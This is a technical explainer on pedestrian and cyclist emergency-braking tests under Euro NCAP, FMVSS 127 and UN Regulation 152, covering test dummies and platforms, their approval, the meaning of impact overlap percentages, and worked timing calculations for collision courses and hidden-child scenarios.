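Euro NCAP calls the adult pedestrian dummy EPTa, the child pedestrian EPTc and the adult cyclist EBTa. The pedestrian sizes and weights below come from AB Dynamics' *Soft Pedestrian 360* (2026), a data sheet for one maker's version, and the cyclist's come from Fritz and colleagues.

| | Adult pedestrian (EPTa) | Child pedestrian (EPTc) | Adult cyclist (EBTa) |
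|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.80 m | 1.15 m | 1.87 m, on the bicycle |
| Weight | 8 kg | 2.6 kg | At most 11 kg |
| Moving parts | Hips and knees; shoulders and neck optional | Hips and knees | Wheels |
| Reference point when crossing | Hip | Hip | Crankshaft |
| Reference point when the car turns | Hip | Not used | Front of the front wheel |
| Reference point when moving ahead of the car | Middle of the back | Not used | Back of the rear wheel |

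The makers differ mainly in how they drive the legs. Humanetics offers fixed leg speeds to match 3, 5 and 8 km/h, and a motion sensor starts them moving. AB Dynamics continuously synchronises the legs with the platform, so the gait also fits while the dummy speeds up or slows down. Both imitate an average stride, but real people walk less evenly. The child dummy has a running posture, although Euro NCAP moves it at 5 km/h, the same speed as the walking adult.

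Limits on collision speed also differ, which affects the runs a laboratory can let end in a hit. An earlier version of AB Dynamics' data sheet *Soft Pedestrian 360* listed the adult at 6 kg with a limit of 80 km/h. The 2026 version lists it at 8 kg with a limit of 60 km/h. That is enough for the crossing scenes, but in the longitudinal scene a car at 80 km/h approaches a walking adult at a relative speed of 75 km/h. This is above the limit, so the test driver would have to brake or steer away if the car did not respond.

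A target has length, so the laboratory needs a reference point on it to aim at the car. The target also needs a fixed outline, because swinging legs would otherwise make the moment of contact depend on the stride. Euro NCAP therefore sets the size of the virtual box around each target. The car's outline is a line through seven points spread across its front, starting 5 cm in from each side. The carmaker supplies the coordinates of these points and the laboratory verifies them. A run can count as an impact when the two outlines meet, even if the foam and the bumper have not quite touched.

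For the cyclist, the choice of reference point makes a large difference, because aiming the crankshaft at the centre of the car produces a different collision from aiming the front wheel there. The front tyre reaches about 1.01 m ahead of the crankshaft and the rear tyre 0.88 m behind it. When the crankshaft is level with the centre of a car 1.8 m wide, the front tyre already extends 11 cm beyond the far side. At 15 km/h, the front tyre would have entered the car's path almost half a second earlier.

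The platform has to move the dummy without being detected by the car's sensors. In 2013 typical platforms were about 90 mm high, which raised the dummy's feet visibly off the road. The self-propelled platform described in Humanetics' *UFOnano Target Carrier* (2023) is 65 mm high, measures 700 by 800 mm and has a metal shell that deflects radar. It reaches 20 km/h, just enough for the fastest cyclist in the grid. Humanetics' *UFOnano Target Carrier* (2025) gives a speed control accuracy of 0.2 km/h, which equals Euro NCAP's tolerance for the pedestrian's speed and leaves the crew no margin for other sources of error.

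Belt-driven platforms are the main alternative. A belt has a limited usable length, so Euro NCAP sets short acceleration distances for the longitudinal cyclist scene and lets laboratories with self-propelled platforms use longer ones. At the BASt workshop, a portal and a very flat cable-driven platform disturbed the sensors least.

### Approval and upkeep

In official tests, laboratories may use only equipment on Euro NCAP's list. To have equipment listed, a supplier submits a dossier under the rules in a bulletin in force since January 2026 (Euro NCAP, 2025). The dossier contains drawings, certificates, test data and an approved laboratory's comparison with an official test. Where relevant, Euro NCAP also wants data from a carmaker or a large parts supplier, ideally from 6 to 12 months of use. Its working group on crash-avoidance tests, which includes the laboratories, reviews the dossier.

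Euro NCAP approves the platform and target as one system, so a platform and a target approved in other pairings still need approval as a pair. The supplier must show at least nine examples of the system meeting each tolerance, such as speed or sideways drift, in runs that include the highest and lowest speeds. Any platform for pedestrian and cyclist tests must also work with all three targets, which prevents a supplier from offering one that works only in the easy scenes.

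The child target from AB Dynamics and its sister company DRI went through this process recently. Its earlier data sheet listed it as compliant with ISO 19206-2 while its approval under the previous supplier bulletin, TB 029 (Euro NCAP, 2023), was still "in progress". Euro NCAP approved it in June 2026, according to AB Dynamics' *Soft Pedestrian 360 Child approved by Euro NCAP* (2026). Meeting the ISO standard is therefore necessary but not sufficient for Euro NCAP approval. Youd (2026) reports in *Euro NCAP approves AB Dynamics child pedestrian ADAS test target* that DRI tuned the target's reflectivity with its own radar and lidar measuring systems, and that foam now encases the motors in its legs.

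Laboratories could already buy child targets for Euro NCAP tests from 4activeSystems and Humanetics, so the approval widens their choice. But outsiders learn little from it about how closely the dummy resembles a child, because Euro NCAP keeps the dossiers confidential and, under the ISO standard, the maker itself certifies that its product conforms. Some makers also obtain independent certification. 4activeSystems' *Why Certification Matters for ADAS Targets* advertises that TÜV, a German inspection organisation, has certified its cyclist dummy. A published comparison with real children would be even more useful.

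The laboratory has to keep the dummy in the state that Euro NCAP approved. ISO requires a check after each repair, and the cyclist draft requires the crew to verify posture and dimensions after every collision before the next run. CATS recommended a tool with a reference shape for quickly correcting the angle of an arm or leg. It also set limits for the outer fabric, including more than 6,000 hours of resistance to fading, because a bleached shirt changes the contrast for a camera. The cyclist may not sway sideways by more than 5 degrees.

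Wear in the radar-reflecting layer is harder to spot than a bent knee. *Vehicle Test Device Radar Return Characteristics*, by Zeits, examined for NHTSA whether crews could measure radar cross section in the field and how much wear changes it, but it used car-shaped targets. ISO's advice on field checks of pedestrian dummies is in a non-binding annex, so a laboratory could replace a torn sleeve correctly and still not know whether the radar echo had changed. Suppliers must tell Euro NCAP about changes to a product and may lose their place on the list if they don't.

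### How a poor target shows up in the results

If a car recognises a dummy later than it would a real person, even by a fraction of a second, the test makes the car look worse than it is. Suppose a car braking at 9 m/s² would stop from 40 km/h just short of the dummy. If recognition takes 0.2 seconds longer, the car travels another 2.2 m before it brakes and hits the dummy at about 23 km/h. The engineer cannot tell from the record of that run whether the software was slow or the dummy's legs were too close together.

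Comparing results across cars can help identify what is wrong with a dummy. A worn-through foil layer should worsen the results of cars that rely on radar but not those that rely on cameras, and a bad posture should have the opposite effect. Cars that combine both sensors are the most awkward case, because their software may respond late when the camera detects a person and the radar detects hardly anything. This is partly why Lemmen and colleagues rejected separate dummies for separate sensors.

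A dummy with an uneven echo makes the car brake early in one run and late in the next, even though the crew has changed nothing. But this variation can also have other causes. In a second workshop, near Barcelona, Lemmen and colleagues saw some variation even under constant conditions, mostly in prototype cars. At BASt, the cars sometimes recognised the same dummy early and sometimes late, apparently because of what stood behind it. Euro NCAP now requires the background to be free of highly reflective surfaces and shapes that resemble the target.

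A dummy that is too easy to detect is the error laboratories are least likely to catch. A metal joint or a bare patch of platform can strengthen the radar echo, so the car brakes earlier than it would for a person. Every run then appears successful, and nobody has a reason to look for a fault. The only protection is to compare the dummy's measurements with those of people before testing, and with its own earlier measurements as it ages.

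Carmakers can have a similar problem during development. Euro NCAP strongly recommends approved targets for their in-house work but requires them only in official tests. A team that tunes its braking on a brighter or better-shaped dummy may predict a better result than its car achieves in the official laboratory test.

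## What an impact overlap percentage means

In Euro NCAP's code CPNA-25, which names an adult walking from the nearside, 25 is the impact location. This is the point across the car's width, in per cent, where the target's reference point would meet the car if nobody reacted. The nearside edge is 0%, the centre is 50% and the farside edge is 100%. On a car 1.80 m wide, 25% is 0.45 m from the nearside edge.

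The vehicle width excludes door mirrors, side lamps and flexible mudguards. A mirror that sticks out 15 cm reaches about −8% on this scale, so a car can hurt someone who is outside its path according to the scale.

When NHTSA was writing FMVSS 127, the carmaker FCA proposed positioning the dummy by percentages of a standard lane instead of the car's width, which would save measuring every car. NHTSA replied that no universally accepted test lane exists, and that a position suitable for a full-size pickup might miss a Fiat 500. The example is exaggerated. The 25% point of a pickup 2.0 m wide is 0.5 m from its centre, and a car 1.6 m wide extends 0.8 m to each side, so the small car would still hit the dummy. But it would do so at 19% of its own width, which is a harder test, so NHTSA was right to refuse.

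### Two meanings of overlap

FMVSS 127 and many research papers call the impact location "overlap". In a 25% overlap test, the dummy's hip is a quarter of the way across the car's front, and the car hits the whole body, not just a quarter of it. A 50% overlap is a central hit.

NHTSA chose 25% as its lowest value so that the dummy would be fully in the car's path. At 10%, which only Euro NCAP uses, part of the body can be outside that path. A dummy with shoulders 50 cm wide, walking ahead of a 1.80 m wide car at the 10% point, extends about 7 cm past the car's edge.

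In a barrier crash test, overlap means the share of the car's width that hits the barrier. A 100% overlap is a full frontal crash, and a 25% overlap is a hit on one corner. Car-to-car tests can also use the word this way. If both cars are 1.80 m wide and parallel, the two scales convert as follows.

| Impact location (centre of the other car) | Share of the width in contact |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
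| 25% or 75% | 75% |
| 0% or 100% | 50% |
| −25% or 125% | 25% |

Euro NCAP uses all these locations when a car approaches the rear of another car, and it describes a head-on case at 50% as "full overlap". Values below 0% and above 100% make sense when the target is a car, because its centre can be outside the approaching car's path while part of its bodywork is still inside. A pedestrian at −25% would be 45 cm outside the path of a 1.80 m wide car, so the car would normally miss.

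The parts supplier Bosch asked NHTSA to replace "overlap" with "percentage of the vehicle's width". The agency declined because it considered the terms synonymous and because "overlap" matched its crashworthiness regulations. The second reason is weak because in crashworthiness tests "overlap" usually means the share of the width in contact.

Giving a striking point for each party would remove the ambiguity. ISO-MME, a forum for the data format in which carmakers send Euro NCAP their own track results, has published slides that do this. For a run into the back of a car at the 25% location, the striking point is 25% on the front of the test car and 50% on the rear of the other car. A run into the back of a walking adult at the same location has the same two numbers, although a far smaller share of the test car's front makes contact.

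The slides also list mistakes in the first version of the Euro NCAP protocol, including a turning-cyclist case marked 100% that should have been 50%. In the slides, the nearside is the right-hand side of the car, which is correct only where traffic drives on the right. A British laboratory that copied the numbers without swapping sides would test the mirror image of the intended scene.

### Cyclists and side impacts

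A pedestrian is short from front to back, so it matters little which part of the body the laboratory aims at the car. A bicycle is nearly 1.9 m long, so the choice of reference point matters more, and it changes with the test scenario. For a crossing cyclist, Euro NCAP uses the crankshaft. When the crankshaft of a cyclist coming from the nearside is 10% of the way across the front of a 1.80 m wide car, the front tyre is already at 66%. When the crankshaft is at 90%, the front tyre is 0.83 m beyond the car's far side, and the car hits the back half of the bicycle.

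The car would hit some part of the bicycle at any crankshaft overlap from −56% to 149%. The crossing tests cover only 10% to 90%, so they leave out collisions in which the car clips a wheel and the rider's hips are outside its path. These collisions are presumably less deadly, but they are also the hardest for the car to predict.

In turning scenarios the reference point is the front of the front wheel instead of the crankshaft, so the same percentage is a harder test because the bicycle spends less time in the car's path before impact. For example, if a cyclist riding at 15 km/h crosses the path of a 1.80 m wide car at a right angle from the nearside, and the front tyre is set to hit the centre of the car's front, the bicycle is in the car's path for 0.22 seconds before impact. That is about half as long as when the crankshaft is set to reach the centre.

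For a cyclist riding ahead of the car, the reference point is the back of the rear wheel. This choice doesn't affect the overlap percentage in this scenario, because every point along the bicycle's centreline is the same lateral distance from the car's edge. It only sets the point on the bicycle to which the distance from the car is measured.

When a car turns across a cyclist riding beside it, the cyclist may hit the side of the car. A percentage of the car's width cannot describe that collision, so Euro NCAP uses a percentage of its length, with 0% at the rear and 100% at the front. The planned side impact is at 75%. On a car 4.5 m long, the cyclist's front wheel meets the car 1.1 m behind its front end, roughly at the car's front wheel.

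The table for this scene has columns headed "100%", "75% (side)" and "0%", which seem to mix the two scales. Farside turns use the 100% column and nearside turns use the 0% column, which fits the two front corners on the width scale. On the length scale, 0% would put the cyclist at the back of the car.

An impact overlap percentage describes the planned alignment, which may differ from the place of first contact. For example, Euro NCAP notes that if a laboratory turns a car target at an angle, a corner may touch before the reference point arrives.

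### The American and United Nations definitions

The eCFR text of FMVSS 127 defines overlap as the percentage of the car's overall width that the dummy "traverses". Testers count from the side the dummy comes from. An adult coming from the right with a 25% overlap therefore meets the same part of the car as in a Euro NCAP nearside test at 25%, because the nearside in America is the right. An adult coming from the left with a 25% overlap would be at 75% on the Euro NCAP scale. The standard avoids this conflict by testing the runner from the left only at 50%, where both scales agree. Researchers who add other impact points to the American procedure have to state which scale they use.

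One dummy in the American tests stands still, so the word "traverses" doesn't fit every test. The standard places that dummy at 25% from the right, as it does the adult who walks ahead of the car. The planned overlap is 50% for the hidden child and 25% or 50% for the adult crossing from the right.

UN Regulation 152 does not use overlap percentages because the planned impact point in its tests is always the centre of the car. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces the regulation's text. This draft rule would make the regulation's requirements compulsory for new models from November 2027. In the cyclist tests, the laboratory measures the planned impact point at the bicycle's crankshaft.

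| | Euro NCAP | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Impact location | Overlap | Impact point |
| Counted from | Nearside edge | Side the dummy comes from | Centreline |
| Locations for crossing pedestrians | 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% (hidden child 25, 50 and 75%) | 25 and 50% | Centre only |
| Tolerance | Car within 0.05 m of its line; no separate limit on the location | Within 0.15 m of the specified overlap | Within 0.1 m of the centreline |

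The American tolerance of ±0.15 m equals about 8 percentage points on a 1.80 m car, so a run planned at 25% is valid anywhere from 17 to 33%. At impact, an adult dummy walking at 5 km/h has been in the car's path for between 0.22 and 0.43 seconds, so this time can differ by a factor of two between valid runs of the same test. The tolerance has a smaller relative effect at the centre, where the time ranges from 0.54 to 0.76 seconds.

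Bosch was concerned about a separate tolerance in the proposal, which lets the car drift 0.3 m from its intended line. If nothing else limited the error, a run planned at 25% overlap could end at 42%, and one planned at 50% could end at 33%. Bosch wanted a limit of an eighth of the car's width, or 0.22 m for an average car. NHTSA answered that a tighter limit of 0.15 m applies to the overlap itself, wherever the car is in its lane.

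The UN regulation has a second, wider limit. Its table of maximum impact speeds applies when the expected impact point is within 0.2 m of the centre, which is 39 to 61% on a 1.80 m car. Beyond that, according to the text in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft, the system must not switch off or unreasonably change its strategy, but no maximum impact speed applies. Approval therefore gives no measured result for the nearside quarter of the car's front, although pedestrian collisions were most common there in the AEB Group's British data.

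Euro NCAP also lets the impact location vary in some runs. In one of its robustness layers, a test driver takes over the steering 4 seconds before the expected impact and drives naturally, without watching the dummy. In a straight crossing scene, the impact location has to fall within the range where the manufacturer predicted that the car would perform, and the laboratory compares the result with the nearest point of the standard grid. In a turn, the impact location may be up to 20% from the planned one, presumably as a percentage of the car's width, which would be 36 cm on a 1.80 m car.

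### Why the percentage changes the difficulty

A dummy that comes from the nearside has to cross more of the car's front to reach a higher percentage, so it is in the car's path for longer before the impact. That time is the distance it crosses divided by its speed. The table is for a car 1.80 m wide, with time counted from when the dummy's hip crosses the car's edge.

| Impact location | Adult from the nearside, 5 km/h | Adult from the farside, 8 km/h |
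|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 s | 0.73 s |
| 25% | 0.32 s | 0.61 s |
| 50% | 0.65 s | 0.41 s |
| 75% | 0.97 s | 0.20 s |
| 90% | 1.17 s | 0.08 s |

The order of difficulty reverses for the farside, because Euro NCAP always counts from the nearside edge. CPNA-25 is a hard test and CPNA-75 a fairly easy one, whereas CPFA-75 is harder than CPFA-25. On the American scale, a low number means the car has little time to react, whichever side the pedestrian comes from. This makes the American scale more convenient for comparing difficulty, while the European scale is better for recording which part of the car hits the pedestrian.

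If a car didn't brake until the pedestrian was in front of it, these times would determine whether it could stop. Braking at 9 m/s², it could stop from only 21 km/h in a nearside test at 25%, but from 63 km/h at 75%. To stop from higher speeds, it has to start braking while the pedestrian is still beside its path. At 60 km/h, it must start braking when the dummy has 1.29 m left to walk to the impact point. At that moment, the dummy's hip is 6 cm inside the path in the 75% test, 39 cm outside it in the 50% test and 84 cm outside it in the 25% test.

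Braking for a person who is 84 cm outside the path is only right if that person keeps walking. The 25% test encourages engineers to make vehicles brake earlier, which in real traffic means more stops for people who were about to wait at the kerb. The conflict between passing the test and avoiding unnecessary stops is much smaller in the 75% test.

Slowing down also helps more at a high percentage. In a nearside test at 75%, the dummy's hip has 0.45 m left to travel before it leaves the car's path, compared with 1.35 m at 25%. At 75%, a car that arrives a little late may therefore pass behind the dummy without having stopped.

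Difficulty also depends on how easily a small error turns the forecast from a hit into a miss. A dummy at 90% from the nearside is in the car's path for well over a second before impact. But if the car measures the dummy's speed just 0.3 km/h too high two seconds before impact, it will forecast that the hip clears the far edge. For a hit at the centre, the error would have to be 1.6 km/h. At 10%, a similarly small underestimate of the speed also makes the car forecast a miss, and the time in the path is short as well, which makes it the hardest of the nearside locations.

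Measuring by percentage also gives wide cars a small advantage. At the 50% location, an adult from the nearside has been in the path of a 2.0 m wide car for 0.72 seconds, and of a 1.65 m wide car for 0.59 seconds. If both cars brake only when the hip crosses the edge, the wide car can stop from 47 km/h and the narrow one from 38 km/h. The test leaves out that on a real street the wide car also hits people whom the narrow car would miss.

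### People walking ahead of the car

When the dummy stands or walks ahead of the car, it is in the path for the whole run, so the overlap percentage no longer affects how long the car has to react, but it does affect whether a driver would steer instead of braking. Porsche told NHTSA that at 25% overlap, a driver can avoid the pedestrian by swerving much later than the car can by braking. A driver who has seen the pedestrian and plans to steer round them may therefore see the car's braking as a false alarm.

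A rough calculation supports Porsche's claim that the conflict between braking and steering arises at lower speeds when the pedestrian is near the edge of the car. Suppose the car can accelerate sideways at a steady 5 m/s² and the pedestrian is half a metre wide. To clear a pedestrian at 25%, a 1.80 m wide car needs to shift 0.70 m, which takes 0.53 seconds. Above about 34 km/h, the car has to start braking earlier than that. That threshold is about 44 km/h for a pedestrian at the centre and about 55 km/h for a stopped car of the same width straight ahead.

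NHTSA declined to accept steering in its tests because it considers braking in the lane safer, particularly in towns. From 50 km/h, Euro NCAP lets manufacturers use a system that helps the driver steer round a pedestrian or cyclist ahead. The car must stay in its lane at 10% and 75% overlap, but at 25% and 50% it may move partly into the next lane if that lane is free.

### Measured differences between impact locations

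The clearest published effect of impact location is for pedestrians crossing at night. NHTSA left the 25% test out of its night programme because it concluded from its own results that cars could not practicably pass it at the speeds that matter most. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that a quarter of the cars in a limited NHTSA study had passed. Cars did much better at 50%, where five of six model year 2023 cars met the requirement with high beams and four with low beams. The two groups of cars differed, so the difference in pass rates is only a rough guide to the effect of impact location.

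The lidar maker Luminar called NHTSA's choice of overlaps arbitrary. NHTSA replied that testing a central hit at high speed would bring more benefit than testing a 25% hit with a lower top speed. This is defensible as a choice between two tests, since speed strongly affects whether a pedestrian survives. But the agency could have required both, with a lower top speed for the 25% test, so that cars had to show some ability to brake at night for a person near their edge.

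Results from the other American night scenes don't establish how much the location matters. The same six cars all avoided a standing dummy at 25% with high beams, but only three avoided it with low beams. With a dummy walking ahead at 25%, four cars passed with high beams and one with low beams. In both scenes the dummy faces away and is in the car's path throughout, and the top speeds differ from those in the crossing test, so any of these factors might explain the results.

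The AEB Group's early child test is consistent with the night results, but the group changed both the impact location and the child's speed. A clean comparison would require driving one car at all five locations with the same speed, light and dummy. The Euro NCAP grid is laid out this way, but the laboratory tests only a sample of its points. For the rest, the difference between a 25% and a 75% result is the manufacturer's prediction.

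## Calculating a collision course at constant speed

To make a dummy meet a car's front at 25% or 75% of the car's width, the laboratory has to start the dummy at the right moment. It calculates that moment by assuming constant velocity, meaning that the car and the dummy both keep their speed and direction until they meet. Real pedestrians often change speed or direction, but a dummy can hold both constant, and a robot-driven car does so until it brakes automatically. The assumption makes the calculation simple enough to do by hand. The same calculation gives how far a small timing error moves the impact location, and how long a car has to react when a child comes out from behind a parked car.

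### The formula for a crossing

Suppose a target crosses the car's path at a right angle, coming from the nearside. Four quantities determine where it meets the car:

- **v** is the target's speed.
- **d** is the target's starting distance from the car's centreline.
- **t** is the time the car takes to reach the target's path, counted from the moment the target starts.
- **W** is the car's width.

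In the time t the target covers a distance v·t. If that equals d, the target is on the centreline when the car arrives, so the impact location is 50%. If the target has gone further, it is past the centreline by v·t − d. Dividing by W turns this distance into a share of the car's width, so the impact location p is:

p = 1/2 + (v·t − d)/W

A target from the farside crosses the other way. Euro NCAP still counts from the nearside edge, so the sign changes:

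p = 1/2 − (v·t − d)/W

Laboratories usually choose the impact location first and then calculate the time. For a nearside target, rearranging gives t = (d + (p − 1/2)·W)/v. Multiplying t by the car's speed V gives the car's distance from the target's path when the target should start.

The formula treats the target as a single point, such as the hip. A crossing adult is about half a metre across the shoulders, so the car reaches the dummy's outline about 25 cm before it reaches the hip. At 40 km/h the car covers this distance in 0.02 seconds, and the impact location shifts by less than 2 percentage points. At 10 km/h the shift is about 7 points, which is large enough to be worth correcting.

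### The simplest case

In the BRAVE research project, Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues drove their automated car at a pedestrian dummy. The dummy started 6 m from the car's centreline and moved at 5 km/h (1.39 m/s) towards the centre of the car's front. For a central impact the formula reduces to t = d/v, so the dummy needed 6/1.39 = 4.32 seconds. A car at 40 km/h covers 48 m in that time, so it had to be that far away when the dummy started moving. At 30 km/h, the other speed in the trials, the distance is 36 m.

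A shortcut for central impacts is to multiply the walker's starting distance by the ratio of the two speeds. A car at 40 km/h is eight times as fast as the walker, so it has to start eight times as far from the meeting point, at 8 × 6 m = 48 m.

This calculation assumes that the dummy walks at full speed from its first step, which no platform can do. If the platform accelerates steadily over the first metre, it averages half the walking speed over that metre and loses 0.72 seconds. Without a correction, the dummy would be 1 m short of the centreline when the car arrived. For a car 1.80 m wide, the impact location would be −6%, with the hip 10 cm outside the car's path. Adding the acceleration distance to d corrects for steady acceleration.

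### Euro NCAP's starting distances

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), a bulletin on the disturbances that a laboratory can add to a run, gives the distances for Euro NCAP's own crossings. The adult from the nearside starts 4.0 m from the car's centreline and accelerates over the first 1.0 m. The running adult from the farside starts 6.0 m from the centreline and accelerates over the first 1.5 m. Each starting point is the same for every impact location, so the laboratory changes only the timing.

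For CPNA-25, with a car 1.80 m wide at 40 km/h, the calculation has three steps:

1. The dummy accelerates steadily over 1.0 m to 5 km/h. This takes 1.44 seconds, at just under 1 m/s².
2. The dummy is now 3.0 m from the centreline. The 25% point is 0.45 m short of the centreline, so 2.55 m remain, which take 1.84 seconds. This is the steady-state phase, in which the dummy's speed stays constant.
3. The dummy therefore moves for 3.28 seconds in all. The car covers 36.4 m in that time, so it has to be about 36 m away when the dummy starts.

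The other impact locations differ only in the second step.

| Impact location | Steady-state phase | Time from start to impact | Car's distance when the dummy starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.64 s | 3.08 s | 34.2 m |
| 25% | 1.84 s | 3.28 s | 36.4 m |
| 50% | 2.16 s | 3.60 s | 40.0 m |
| 75% | 2.48 s | 3.92 s | 43.6 m |
| 90% | 2.68 s | 4.12 s | 45.8 m |

The running adult moves at constant speed for about the same time, 2.03 seconds before a central impact. Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2017) already used these distances, starting the steady-state phase 3.0 m from the centreline for the walker and 4.5 m for the runner, but with fewer impact locations.

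Cyclists travel farther than pedestrians at constant speed before impact. The nearside cyclist rides 17.0 m at 15 km/h before a central impact, and the farside cyclist rides 22.0 m at 20 km/h, so both hold their speed for about 4 seconds. Before that, they accelerate while hidden from the car by a row of parked vehicles. If the car's sensors could detect the bicycle while it was still accelerating, software that assumed a constant speed would predict that it would arrive too late to be hit.

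The disturbances in the bulletin shorten the steady-state phase. In one version of CPNA-25, the adult dummy starts from the same place but moves at 8 km/h and needs 1.5 m to accelerate. The steady-state phase then lasts 0.92 seconds, half as long as normal, and the car is only 25 m away when the dummy starts. In another version, the dummy walks at the usual 5 km/h but starts 3.0 m from the centreline, and the steady-state phase lasts 1.12 seconds.

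Euro NCAP can also rotate the dummy's path by up to 20 degrees around the impact point. At 20 degrees, an adult walking at 5 km/h crosses the road at 4.7 km/h and moves along it at 1.7 km/h, which changes the timing very little. A cyclist's starting point shifts more, because a 17 m ride at that angle starts 5.8 m further up or down the road.

The limits on speed and position apply only from the official start of a run. For crossings, Euro NCAP starts the run half a second after the dummy has finished accelerating. This is 1.34 seconds before the impact in the standard CPNA-25 and 0.62 seconds before it in the version with the nearer start. To stop in time, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 60 km/h has to start braking about 1.04 seconds before the impact. The 8 m/s² is a little below the 9 m/s² used in earlier sections, to allow for the time the brakes need to build up pressure. In the version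 with the nearer start, the car would have to react before the run had officially begun.

*AEB / LSS Vulnerable Road User Systems*, the 2024 protocol of the Australasian rating programme ANCAP, starts the dummy's run as Euro NCAP does, but starts the car's run at a TTC of 4 seconds. This seems better, because the laboratory then has to keep the car's approach within limits for long enough to cover any sensible reaction.

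### How timing errors move the impact location

The impact location changes by v/W for every second the car is late. The table gives the change for an error of 0.1 seconds and a car 1.80 m wide.

| Target | Speed | Change in impact location |
|---|---|---|
| Walking adult | 5 km/h | 8 percentage points |
| Running adult | 8 km/h | 12 percentage points |
| Cyclist from behind parked cars | 10 km/h | 15 percentage points |
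| Cyclist from the nearside | 15 km/h | 23 percentage points |
| Cyclist from the farside | 20 km/h | 31 percentage points |

The car's speed does not appear in v/W, so a timing error of 0.1 seconds changes the overlap by the same amount at 10 km/h as at 60 km/h, but the timing error is usually larger in a slow run. Suppose the laboratory starts the dummy when the car passes a fixed mark and corrects nothing afterwards, and the car is 1 km/h too fast, which the protocol allows. In a 40 km/h run, the car arrives 0.08 seconds early and a planned overlap of 25% becomes 19%. In a 10 km/h run, it arrives 0.30 seconds early and the overlap becomes 2%.

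A laboratory therefore has to hold a slow car much closer to its target speed than the rule requires, or time the dummy from the car's measured approach. Errors in the dummy's motion matter less. If it walks 0.2 km/h too fast throughout the steady-state phase of CPNA-25, it ends up 10 cm too far across, which shifts the impact point by 6 percentage points. A 5 cm error in its starting position adds 3 points.

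Simulations can have the same problem when outside software drives the car. The University of Waterloo's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios* describes an open-source simulation of the 2026 tests. Its developers warn that a car may pass only because it never had to react. To address this, they let the simulated target either adjust its speed to stay on a collision course, or wait, start at the right moment and then move at a constant speed.

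Waiting for the right moment is closer to what happens on a track, where the protocol fixes the dummy's speed. Adjusting the speed helps put the car and pedestrian on a collision course, but the adjustment has to stop once the car reacts. Otherwise the pedestrian would slow down whenever the car did, and the car could never avoid a collision by arriving late. WISE Lab's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, the documentation for the same simulation, lists a forced collision for pedestrians in front of turning cars and for pedestrians walking ahead of the car. It lists none for pedestrians who cross in front of a car driving straight, presumably because those crossings are easy to time in advance.

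### What braking does to the impact location

When the car brakes, it arrives later than planned, and the dummy walks further in the extra time. If the car brakes at a rate a for a time T before reaching the dummy's path, it travels a·T²/2 less than it would have in the same time at its original speed V. The delay is the time the car would take to cover that distance at speed V, which is a·T²/(2V).

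If a car at 40 km/h starts braking at 8 m/s² when the TTC is 0.6 seconds, it is 6.67 m from the dummy's path. It reaches the path at √(11.1² − 2 × 8 × 6.67) = 4.1 m/s, or about 15 km/h, after 0.88 seconds instead of 0.6. In the extra 0.28 seconds the dummy walks another 38 cm, which is 21 percentage points on a car 1.80 m wide, so an impact planned at 25% happens at about 46%.

To check the timing of a CPNA-25 run, the laboratory has to calculate where the car and the dummy would have met, using their speeds and positions from just before the car braked. A dent near the centre of the bumper does not show that the run was mistimed.

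The car's forecast of the impact location also changes while it brakes. In the same example, 0.3 seconds after braking begins, the car is travelling at 31 km/h and is 3.7 m from the dummy's path. Its TTC is 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds had it not braked, and the forecast impact location is 35%. If the software assumes constant speed, the forecast impact location moves steadily towards the far side of the car as the car slows down. Software that released the brakes as soon as it forecast a miss could still cause a collision.

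With a planned impact location of 75%, the same braking moves the impact to 96%, so the car hits the dummy at 15 km/h with the last few centimetres of its front. If the car had started braking about 0.03 seconds earlier, the dummy's hip would have just left the car's path as the car arrived at 13 km/h. To stop completely, the car would have had to start braking at a TTC of at least 0.69 seconds.

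Gentle early braking has an even larger effect. Suppose a car at 40 km/h is 2 seconds from hitting a pedestrian at the 75% point and immediately slows to 34 km/h. It arrives 0.35 seconds later than it would have, which moves the forecast impact location to 102%, just outside the car's path. To miss a pedestrian heading for the 25% point, the car would have to slow to about 27 km/h. In either case, the car avoids the collision without an emergency stop.

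The effect is larger for faster targets. In the 0.6-second example, a runner from the farside moves another 34 percentage points towards the nearside, so a planned 75% becomes 41%, and a planned 25% becomes −9%, which puts the hip outside the car's path. A cyclist at 15 km/h moves 64 points. If the crankshaft was planned to meet the centre of the car, it is at 114% when the car arrives, beyond the far side, but the car still hits the back half of the bicycle.

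These calculations don't apply to a person moving ahead of the car in the same direction, because their position across its width doesn't depend on timing. The TTC is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car at 40 km/h behind a cyclist at 15 km/h closes the gap at 25 km/h, so at a TTC of 4 seconds it is 27.8 m behind. To avoid a collision, the car only has to slow to the cyclist's speed, so it can start braking as late as a TTC of 0.43 seconds, when it is 3.0 m from the rear wheel.

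### When a hidden child comes into view

For the test with a hidden child, the Euro NCAP bulletin puts the two parked cars 1.0 m from the side of the test car, and the front of the nearer one 1.0 m short of the child's path. The calculation below assumes that:

- the test car is 1.80 m wide and its sensor is at the centre of its front
- the parked cars completely hide whatever is behind them
- the child walks at 5 km/h towards the centre of the car's front
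- the software needs the child's hip in view before it can react
- the car brakes at 8 m/s² without any delay.

Let c be the distance from the test car's centreline to the side of the parked cars, which is 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 m. Let g be the 1.0 m between the nearest parked car and the child's path. On a collision course, the sight line from the car to the child always has the slope v/V. The child comes into view when this line just clears the front corner of the parked car. At that moment the child is c + g·v/V from the centreline, and the time left before the impact is:

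time in view = c/v + g/V

For a car at 40 km/h, this is 1.37 + 0.09 = 1.46 seconds. The car is 16.2 m away and the child is 2.0 m from the centreline. The car has to start braking at least 0.69 seconds before the impact to stop, so its sensors and software have 0.76 seconds to recognise the child.

| Car speed | Child in view before impact | Car's distance at that moment | Latest braking before impact | Time left to recognise the child |
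|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.73 s | 4.8 m | 0.17 s | 1.55 s |
| 20 km/h | 1.55 s | 8.6 m | 0.35 s | 1.20 s |
| 30 km/h | 1.49 s | 12.4 m | 0.52 s | 0.97 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.46 s | 16.2 m | 0.69 s | 0.76 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.44 s | 20.0 m | 0.87 s | 0.57 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.43 s | 23.8 m | 1.04 s | 0.39 s |

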